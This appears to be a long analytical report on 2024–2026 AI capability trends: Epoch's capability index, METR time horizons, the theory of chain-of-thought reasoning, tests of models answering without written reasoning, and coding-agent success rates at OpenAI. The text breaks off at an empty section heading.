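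Progress among reasoning models shows no sign of slowing. The best score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model set a new record in the 12 weeks between then and Epoch's data collection, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came within 1.5 points. Gaps like this are normal when a handful of companies each release a few models a year. An earlier gap between records, from o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, lasted more than three months.

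The next records were well above the trend line. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. The trend line Epoch fitted in September predicted 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and just below the top of the interval.

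Epoch's scores shift a little between versions of the index, but its data from the end of 2025 and from September 2026 use the same two fixed points, 130 and 150. No model that scored above 150 in the older data moved by more than 1.3 points. A shift that large could put Fable 5.2 just inside or just outside the interval, but the model would still be well above the line. Scores so far above the upper fixed point are also less certain, and even in the September data, Claude Fable 5 had a 90% interval of more than 6 points. One high score is not enough to show that the trend has steepened again, but it is hard to reconcile with a stall.

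### METR's doubling times

METR's data also show faster growth. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of tasks and compared growth rates under the old and new sets:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
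| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 196-day figure for the new tasks still relies on old results for models from before 2023. Growth is faster when measured from a later starting year, as one would expect if progress had accelerated.

Part of the increase comes from the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed. METR considers the new set better but says it probably measures a slightly different trend. The 131-day figure also has a wide 95% interval, from 107 to 161 days.

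The measure has since run into a limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
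| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of three and a half in under five months, from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. But even these two models' intervals overlap, so the data can't show precisely how fast the horizon was growing.

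When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its success rate would fall to 50% only on tasks longer than those METR has.

If the time horizon had kept doubling every 89 days since April, it would now be about 115 hours, or nearly three working weeks. METR could not confirm or refute that with its January task set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports, based on METR's tests of public models, that capabilities relevant to AI research were still rising quickly while becoming harder to measure. A flat or missing time horizon for a recent model may therefore mean only that METR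 has run out of hard enough tasks.

### When the trend changed

An earlier study by Epoch AI, using data up to December 2025, dated the speed-up in the ECI to 8 April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. This counts against reasoning models as the cause, since the speed-up should not have begun before they existed.

That study fitted two connected straight lines and used a computer to choose the date where they met. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 points a year after. The 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so even the latest plausible date was three weeks before o1-preview. The same approach dated the bend in METR's time horizon trend to October 2024, shortly after o1-preview.

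The early date may be partly a product of the method. Because the two lines had to meet, the fit could not include a jump. Suppose that capability really did jump in September 2024 and then rise faster. A fit without a jump has to start the steeper line early, so that it has climbed far enough by September. Epoch's later lines for reasoning and other models show how large this effect could be. They start 4.7 points apart and differ in slope by 7.8 points a year, so they cross at

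*t* = −4.7 ÷ 7.8 ≈ −0.6 years

That is early February 2024, so this method would show a bend around the spring even if nothing had changed until September.

But non-reasoning models did improve faster during 2024. In the September data from Epoch AI, the record rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the following year, the best score by a non-reasoning model rose 11 points, ending with GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year combines an almost flat year with a fast one. In June 2024, before anyone outside the companies could use a reasoning model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.5 points higher than Claude 3 Opus had less than four months earlier.

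The scores of these early models are too uncertain to date any speed-up exactly. GPT-4's 90% interval, for example, runs from 121 to 130. And 2023 may look flat because OpenAI was so far ahead that its rivals needed a year to catch up. Still, something besides long chains of thought was probably already helping in 2024, perhaps better post-training. Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the June version although their pretraining loss was nearly the same, and Epoch does not count either as a reasoning model. Developers may have been using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers before they used it to teach long reasoning.

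### Several causes at once

The labels "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" cover several changes that came within a few months of each other, so a trend line cannot separate their effects. Epoch AI lists three: companies used more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, and they released models that wrote out their reasoning.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 came out within a month of each other and share a base model. In the September data from Epoch AI, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. The "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 from July 2025 score 139.0 and 144.8. Reasoning training and longer answers together added about 6 points in each pair, more than the jump between Epoch's two lines.

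The faster rate is harder to explain. If reasoning training had been a single improvement, scores would have jumped once and then gone back to rising at 6 points a year. Companies must have kept finding gains, whether from more reinforcement learning, better base models, longer answers or something else. Researchers can separate some of these causes by testing models that must answer without writing out their reasoning.

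### A second speed-up at Anthropic

The ECI's overall record doesn't show differences between companies. nostalgebraist argues that the change in 2024 was a change at OpenAI, whose models overtook everyone else's and set most of the records for a while. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025. Its models had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI's before each company's change, so Anthropic was then able to catch up.

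The September data from Epoch AI allow a rough check. The table gives the gain in each company's best score over each year:

| Year ending 1 September | OpenAI | Anthropic | Best of any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +3 | +9 | +4 |
| 2025 | +21 | +14 | +20 |
| 2026 | +12 | +18 | +12 |

OpenAI gained the most in the year that included o1, and Anthropic gained the most a year later. Anthropic's gains had also grown in the year to September 2025, so its change looks more gradual here than nostalgebraist suggests. Yearly totals are too coarse to show when it happened, though. The fall from 20 points to 12 in the last column may not be a slowdown, because the 20 points include the one-off jump to reasoning models.

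METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a different explanation for Anthropic's recent progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. The team interviewed staff about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

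METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

| Estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
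| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the speed-up may have begun for a mixture of reasons, but that METR thinks AI is the main reason it has continued. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the confidential version.

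Outsiders can't properly check that conclusion, because Anthropic required METR to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its reasons for giving AI so much of the credit. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. METR's funding is less of a concern, since it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The companies do give METR free access to their models.

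### How much would AI have to help?

Cotra works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working if AI had doubled the company's rate of progress. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to make up the whole difference. When compute and algorithms contribute equally at first, algorithmic progress must triple to double the total. If algorithms contribute twice as much as compute, it must become 2.5 times as fast.
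2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new rate. Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because people often misjudge their own productivity and Cotra's estimate rests on simple assumptions she calls very uncertain. If experiments matter more than labor, the necessary boost would be even larger. The calculation still shows that METR's explanation requires AI to be speeding up research far more than twofold.

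### Which explanation fits better

nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help with research is needed to explain the pattern. OpenAI's rate doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to do much research, and no one credited them with it. Anthropic's rate then doubled in a similar way. If agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best models should be improving at about four times the original rate, and they are not.

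A single large model could also explain part of Anthropic's speedup. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit well with a jump at Claude Mythos, a new and larger family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that a single jump with no lasting change in rate could explain the scores of the public models alone, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) dprkay also accepts that a jump alone does not fit the data. Some lasting increase in the rate therefore seems likely, though it may be smaller than METR's main estimate.

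METR's figure of 1.4 times for all developers is evidence against nostalgebraist's view that the industry's rate has been constant since 2024. But this second acceleration depends heavily on the dates chosen. The best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. From then until Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year, or 1.5 times as fast. Without the November score, Epoch's straight line still fits the record well.

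The two explanations overlap. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. Anthropic could have adopted large-scale reasoning training then, and AI could have become important to its research afterward. The public evidence shows that Anthropic sped up, but not how much each factor contributed.

Results from the next year should help show why Anthropic's progress sped up. If the only reason is that Anthropic adopted reasoning training later than OpenAI, its rate of improvement should now stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If the reason is that AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep rising, and it should also rise at other companies that use AI in the same way.

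## Tests without written reasoning: where the gains come from

The more written steps do for a model, the more it should lose when it has to answer immediately. Computer scientists have studied mathematically what those steps do.

### What written steps make possible

Nearly every language model is a transformer, a network of stacked layers. Each layer processes all the input tokens at once and passes its results to the next. A model with 100 layers therefore takes 100 consecutive steps to produce each token, whether the question is easy or hard. It can do a huge amount of work in parallel within a layer, but it can't finish a calculation that needs more consecutive steps than it has layers.

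A model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, then running through its layers again with that result as input. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the same 100-layer model can take up to a million steps in sequence.

A standard test problem is to compose a long list of permutations, or rearrangements. Five objects start in the order A B C D E, and the model has to give their order after a series of moves:

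| Move | Order afterward |
|---|---|
| Swap the 1st and 2nd | B A C D E |
| Swap the 2nd and 5th | B E C D A |
| Move the first object to the end | E C D A B |
| Swap the 1st and 3rd | D C E A B |
| Swap the 2nd and 4th | D A E C B |

A model that writes out every row can produce each new one from just the row above and one move. The work per row doesn't grow, so the list can be as long as the limit on answer length allows.

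A model that answers immediately needs a cleverer method. It could merge the moves in pairs, all at the same time, then merge the pairs into fours, and so on. A list of 1,000 moves takes 10 rounds of merging and a list of a million takes 20. The number of rounds grows slowly as the list gets longer, but the model's number of layers is fixed, so any given model will fail on a long enough list.

Merrill and Sabharwal made this kind of limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), proving that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of simple counting gates can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that composing a list of permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as most computer scientists believe,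 no single transformer can compose such lists of every length without writing out intermediate steps.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the same two researchers worked out what written steps add. Here *n* is the length of the input:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Slightly more at best |
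| Proportional to *n* | Also every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking the five objects |
| Any polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Their construction imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and writes one token for each step the machine takes. It assumes that the model's numeric precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, that attention (the mechanism that combines information from different tokens) is split evenly among the best-matching tokens, and that the network uses slightly modified normalization. Real models satisfy these assumptions only roughly.

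Two other groups reached similar conclusions. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. They proved that a transformer of fixed depth can't answer such problems directly at every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial, again assuming that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. A transformer of constant size can solve them by writing out the steps as a student would. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that if each number in the network has a fixed number of bits, *T* written steps are enough to solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on permutation lists and similar tasks, and found that written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially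 in models with few layers.

These theorems fit the 2022 finding by Wei and colleagues that chain-of-thought prompting helped with multi-step problems but did little for single-step ones. But they are a poor guide to what a particular model can do. If each round of merging took two layers, a 100-layer model could do 50 rounds, enough for a list of about a quadrillion moves. So a real model that fails on a list of 50 has failed to learn the merging trick, rather than reached the theoretical limit.

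The theorems also leave open how a model would learn to write good steps, because they prove only that suitable parameters exist. In the small experiments, the researchers supplied the correct steps for the model to copy. In reasoning training, the model has to find useful steps with little more to learn from than whether its final answers are right or wrong.

Some problems have no known way to merge the steps. If a circuit has a thousand gates and each gate depends on the one before it, a program generally has to evaluate them in order. A model that can't write out its steps is at a disadvantage on such problems, however well a company trains it.

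### What reasoning training was worth in 2025

Epoch AI estimated the value of reasoning training in 2025 by converting it into pretraining compute. It asked how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit an S-shaped curve, *f*, to the benchmark scores of one company's ordinary models against their training compute.
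2. Take the reasoning model's score, *S*, and read off the compute at which an ordinary model would reach it.
3. Divide that by *C*, the compute that went into the ordinary model it grew out of.

compute-equivalent gain = *f*⁻¹(*S*) ÷ *C*

On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training compute. Across benchmarks and model pairs, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. The actual increase in training compute was probably less than 20%. Epoch thought the gain might be larger than the gain from the transformer design, at least on these benchmarks.

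Users can turn Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on or off without changing the model's parameters, so Epoch used it to separate the sources of the gain. Epoch compared both settings with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. These gains multiply, so a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each.

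Epoch's split is approximate. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so longer answers account for some of the half that Epoch assigned to training. Turning extended thinking on multiplied the output by a further 10 to 20. Epoch also had to assume that the only difference between the two models was added reasoning training. Anthropic called 3.7 Sonnet an upgraded version of 3.5 Sonnet, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't rule out other changes.

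Ord drew a stronger conclusion, that most of the improvement from reasoning training depends on longer answers and that the training matters mainly because it teaches a model to use them well. Epoch's token counts also suggest that the improvement depends on longer answers, but there is too little data to tell whether this is true of half the improvement or most of it.

The gain also varied by subject. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a compute-equivalent gain four times higher on mock AIME problems than on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch checked, and scored more than 5 points higher on most of the rest.

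### Equal pretraining, unequal capability

OpenAI published better data on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave the pretraining losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. He wanted AI companies to use the measure in shared safety standards. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the data cover 13 models, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's codebase.

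The unit is log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The developer shows the model a text, looks up the probability it gave to each token that really came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of 40.5% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.876 to 41.6%.

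Two weeks later, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and an argument against relying on loss alone. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The losses are OpenAI's, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
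| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has clearly better pretraining but no long chain of thought, the opposite of o3. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o but 12 below o3. Kaplan concluded that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

The near-identical losses fit SemiAnalysis's account that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model. A shared base also makes this comparison more reliable than others on the same chart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens, but such a change would not affect models that share a base. He also notes that OpenAI admitted the amount of test text was small, which matters more for tiny differences than for large ones.

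The figures can't show how much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, because o1 and o3 also wrote out long reasoning on the benchmarks. Equal losses rule out better pretraining as the main cause, but they don't show whether reinforcement learning made o3 better at each step or mostly taught it to take more steps.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026 with GPT-5.3. It had barely moved in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Ord suggests that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. If the fall is real, recent OpenAI models start from much stronger base models than o3 did and should be able to do more before writing anything.

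### Three minutes without writing

*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, measured that ability directly. The researchers assembled 43 benchmarks and made models answer without any chain of thought. They based the main results on tasks with very short answers, because a model that writes a long program can reason in the comments. They then calculated each model's 50% time horizon under these conditions, which they called its no-CoT time horizon.

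The horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Across models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with an interval from 167 to 691 days. METR's ordinary time horizon, for models that can reason and use tools, doubled about every 131 days from 2023 onward. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models have improved more slowly at answering immediately than at working through a problem.

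The time a person needs is an awkward measure of how hard a task is for a model that can't write out its reasoning. A person may need half an hour to read a long document and pick out one suspicious line, while a transformer processes the whole document at once. A puzzle may take a person only two minutes but require 30 deductions in a row. The theory suggests that the puzzle could be harder for the model, even though a person finishes it much faster.

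For many benchmarks, the researchers also relied on Anthropic's Claude to estimate how long people would take. When they used only measured times, the doubling time hardly changed, at 349 days, but the interval widened, with a lower end of 166 days and an upper end of more than five years.

A reader of the paper objected that only one of the short-answer benchmarks had tasks longer than half an hour, so it alone determined the long-task end of the curve. The researchers responded by removing benchmarks one at a time. A few strongly affected the results, but the overall trend remained. This supports slow, steady growth up to mid-2026 but doesn't establish the exact rate.

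### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the same researchers ran GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, on 37 of the benchmarks. These are its scores in mathematics and abstract reasoning, without a chain of thought:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| GSM1k, school word problems | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Looking up a chain of linked facts | 63% | 100% |
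| Cause and effect | 44% | 100% |
| Working out who believes what in a story | 59% | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-1, finding the rule behind grids of colored squares | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder puzzles of the same kind | 1% | 55% |

For comparison, the GPT-3 model that Kojima and colleagues tested in 2022 solved 10.4% of similar school problems without writing out its reasoning. The lookup test matches the theory most closely, because each lookup needs the result of the one before. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, so its layers must be able to carry out at least ten dependent steps.

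These scores made Astra's time horizon hard to calculate. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, but did poorly on some tasks that take people only a minute or two. Its success rate therefore fell only gradually as tasks got longer. When a curve is that flat, a small change in the data moves the 50% point a long way. The direct fit gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours, and the interval had no upper limit.

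The researchers dealt with this by adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming Astra would fail them all. This brought the estimate down to about 19 minutes. They concluded that the true value lies between 8 minutes and an hour, probably around 15 to 40 minutes.

One critic replied that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on such tasks. Judging by its results on the longest real tasks, it might solve around half of new tasks lasting two to four hours. The critic preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes.

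The researchers' own sensitivity check shows how much depends on the assumption. The medians come from repeating the calculation on randomly resampled data:

| Imaginary benchmarks added | Median estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
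| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

The lower end of the interval stays between 7 and 13 minutes in every row, so it depends mostly on the real tests. The upper end comes almost entirely from the imaginary ones. The critic is right that the results don't establish a figure of an hour, though "at least several minutes" is reasonably secure.

Even 8 minutes would break with the earlier trend. At one doubling every 373 days, going from 3 minutes to 8 would take about 17 months, and GPT-5.5 was only months old when Astra appeared. But GPT-5.5's horizon is so uncertain that this comparison is weak evidence. The scores on individual tests are stronger evidence because both models answered the same kinds of questions, though they don't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on similar puzzles.

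Astra's horizon for 80% success was much shorter, at about 60 seconds without the imaginary benchmarks and 90 seconds with them. So it can sometimes immediately answer a problem that would take a person much of an hour, but it is reliable only on very short problems.

### Extra tokens with nothing in them

The researchers also tried giving Astra more tokens to process without letting it reason in words. They added a meaningless count (1, 2, 3 and so on) to the end of each question. On competition mathematics, this helped considerably:

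| Length of the count | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 points |
| 50 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 9.5 points |
| 500 | 12.4 points |
| 1,000 | 11.6 points |

When Wei and colleagues had models write rows of dots in 2022, the dots made no noticeable difference. Astra, however, has evidently learned to use the additional positions. The count is the same for every question, so it can't carry an intermediate result from one run of the network to the next. It lets the network do more work in parallel in each layer, but the number of consecutive steps stays the same. That may be why the benefit leveled off at around 500.

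A long prompt gives a model more room to compute than a short one, even when the model writes no reasoning steps. A test without written reasoning therefore doesn't measure what the model can do with a fixed amount of computation.

### Whether progress needs visible reasoning

On long tasks, the best models still depend heavily on written reasoning. METR's ordinary time horizons had reached many hours by the spring of 2026, while the best-supported figure for immediate answers is only minutes. The theory gives a reason to expect some gap to remain, because a fixed stack of layers can't do an unlimited number of steps that each depend on the one before, however good the base model is.

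But longer chains of thought can't be the only source of recent progress. Without any chain of thought, Astra doubled GPT-5.5's score on competition mathematics and raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 1% to 55%. Improvements of this kind could continue even if longer reasoning stopped helping, so that alone would not show that AI progress had stalled.

The source of Astra's improvement is less certain. The obvious explanation is a better base model, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026. But Astra had also been through post-training, and practice on long solutions may teach a model to carry out steps without writing them down, as it once had to. Researchers would need to run the same tests on the base models behind GPT-5.5 and Astra to separate the two effects, but OpenAI has not released those models.

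As models get better at answering immediately, their written reasoning also becomes more effective. A model that can follow ten lookups per written step could solve a problem with 1,000 lookups in about 100 steps, while a model that can follow only one per step would need 1,000. Companies can use the savings to make answers cheaper or to attempt longer problems at the same price. This may explain why OpenAI's models needed far fewer tokens on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, although better-organized reasoning would have the same effect.

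## Evidence from real work: where gains are large and where they are small

Benchmark gains have carried over to real work in programming and mathematics. On work whose results no program can check, the best models still fall short of a competent employee. Most of these findings come from single measurements, though, and researchers who measured the same kind of work twice have usually found improvement.

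### Problems without an answer key

A model can score well on a benchmark because it saw the questions, or many like them, in training, but an unsolved problem has no published answer to memorize. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

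Mathematics suits this kind of success because a proof is much easier to check than to find. Experts can go through it line by line or use a proof-checking program. However, a solved problem shows what a model can do at its best, and the success may have followed many failures, so it is weak evidence of how likely the model is to solve the next problem.

In programming, the gains are visible in daily work. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 455* that most people he meets at the leading laboratories now write all their code through AI systems, and increasingly have AI write the tests too. Clark works at Anthropic, so he mostly meets early adopters. He also notes that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, close to the limit set by errors in the benchmark.

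Gains differ even between mathematics and software engineering. Lee splits Epoch's capability index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's research staff use coding agents, models that write and run code with little supervision. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked.

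Heavy use of agents does not prove faster progress. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than ever, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025. It expects the work that is hardest to automate to become the bottleneck. The drop in questions that researchers post to its internal help channel is a better sign that the agents are useful. One team has also stopped holding sessions to help colleagues troubleshoot.

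OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and to judge whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed a researcher to step in at least once.

A follow-up in November counted only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

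| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the table does not isolate the models' improvement. Researchers may give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hide some progress. They may also stop assigning tasks they have learned agents can't do, which would exaggerate progress.

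### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

The writer Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He compared two estimates of the longest task a model completes 80% of the time, one from the companies' internal work and one extrapolated by converting scores on Epoch's capability index into METR time horizons. For the same models, Naam found that the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 41 times Google's. His Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates to 13 October.

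He also estimated that the best model on 1 September would have a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The success rates that EconoTimes reports allow a rough check on the 12 minutes. METR's curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon *H* and the steepness *k*, so two success rates are enough to solve for both. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges (on a logarithmic scale) gives:

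| Implied horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his figure for OpenAI looks about right. The table also fits his observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown slowly. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in the same seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far from the 131-day doubling time METR found on its benchmark for models since 2023. The same data can therefore suggest either near-stagnation or rapid growth, depending on which success rate is used.

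The slow growth in the 80% horizon is also the less certain of the two, because estimating it requires extrapolating the curve from tasks that take several hours to tasks that take a few minutes. If agents had completed 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the implied 80% horizon for that month would be 6 minutes, and it would have nearly tripled by October.

The best reply to Naam is that his ratios compare real work with horizons METR never measured. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the longest 80% horizon in the data quoted earlier was 3.1 hours. In March, METR's horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were 5.7 hours at 50% success and 54 minutes at 80%, about seven and four times the internal horizons implied for that month. These ratios are far below Naam's 33, though the comparison is loose because researchers may have been using other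 models.

Part of the remaining gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task, so the same job counts as longer in its data than in OpenAI's.

Naam's critics have also raised the problem of impossible tasks. A benchmark designer makes sure that every task has a solution, but a researcher may ask for a fix that doesn't exist or leave out information the agent needs. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours on solvable tasks, with *k* = 1, and 15% of real requests are impossible:

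| | Every task solvable | 15% impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 80% horizon | 1 hour | 15 minutes |

The 80% horizon falls to a quarter of its original length even though the model hasn't changed. If a fifth of requests were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any length. Nobody has published the real share of impossible requests, so they could explain a lot of the gap or very little.

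Naam is still right about the practical point. Judging by OpenAI's figure for tasks of four to eight hours, a manager who read that models can handle day-long tasks and assigned them unsupervised would be disappointed about two times in three. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, not a stall, and disputes only that AI's help with research will soon make progress explode.

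His data leave out most of what is known about Anthropic, because the company has not published comparable figures and it redacted much of METR's assessment.

### Work that people have to judge

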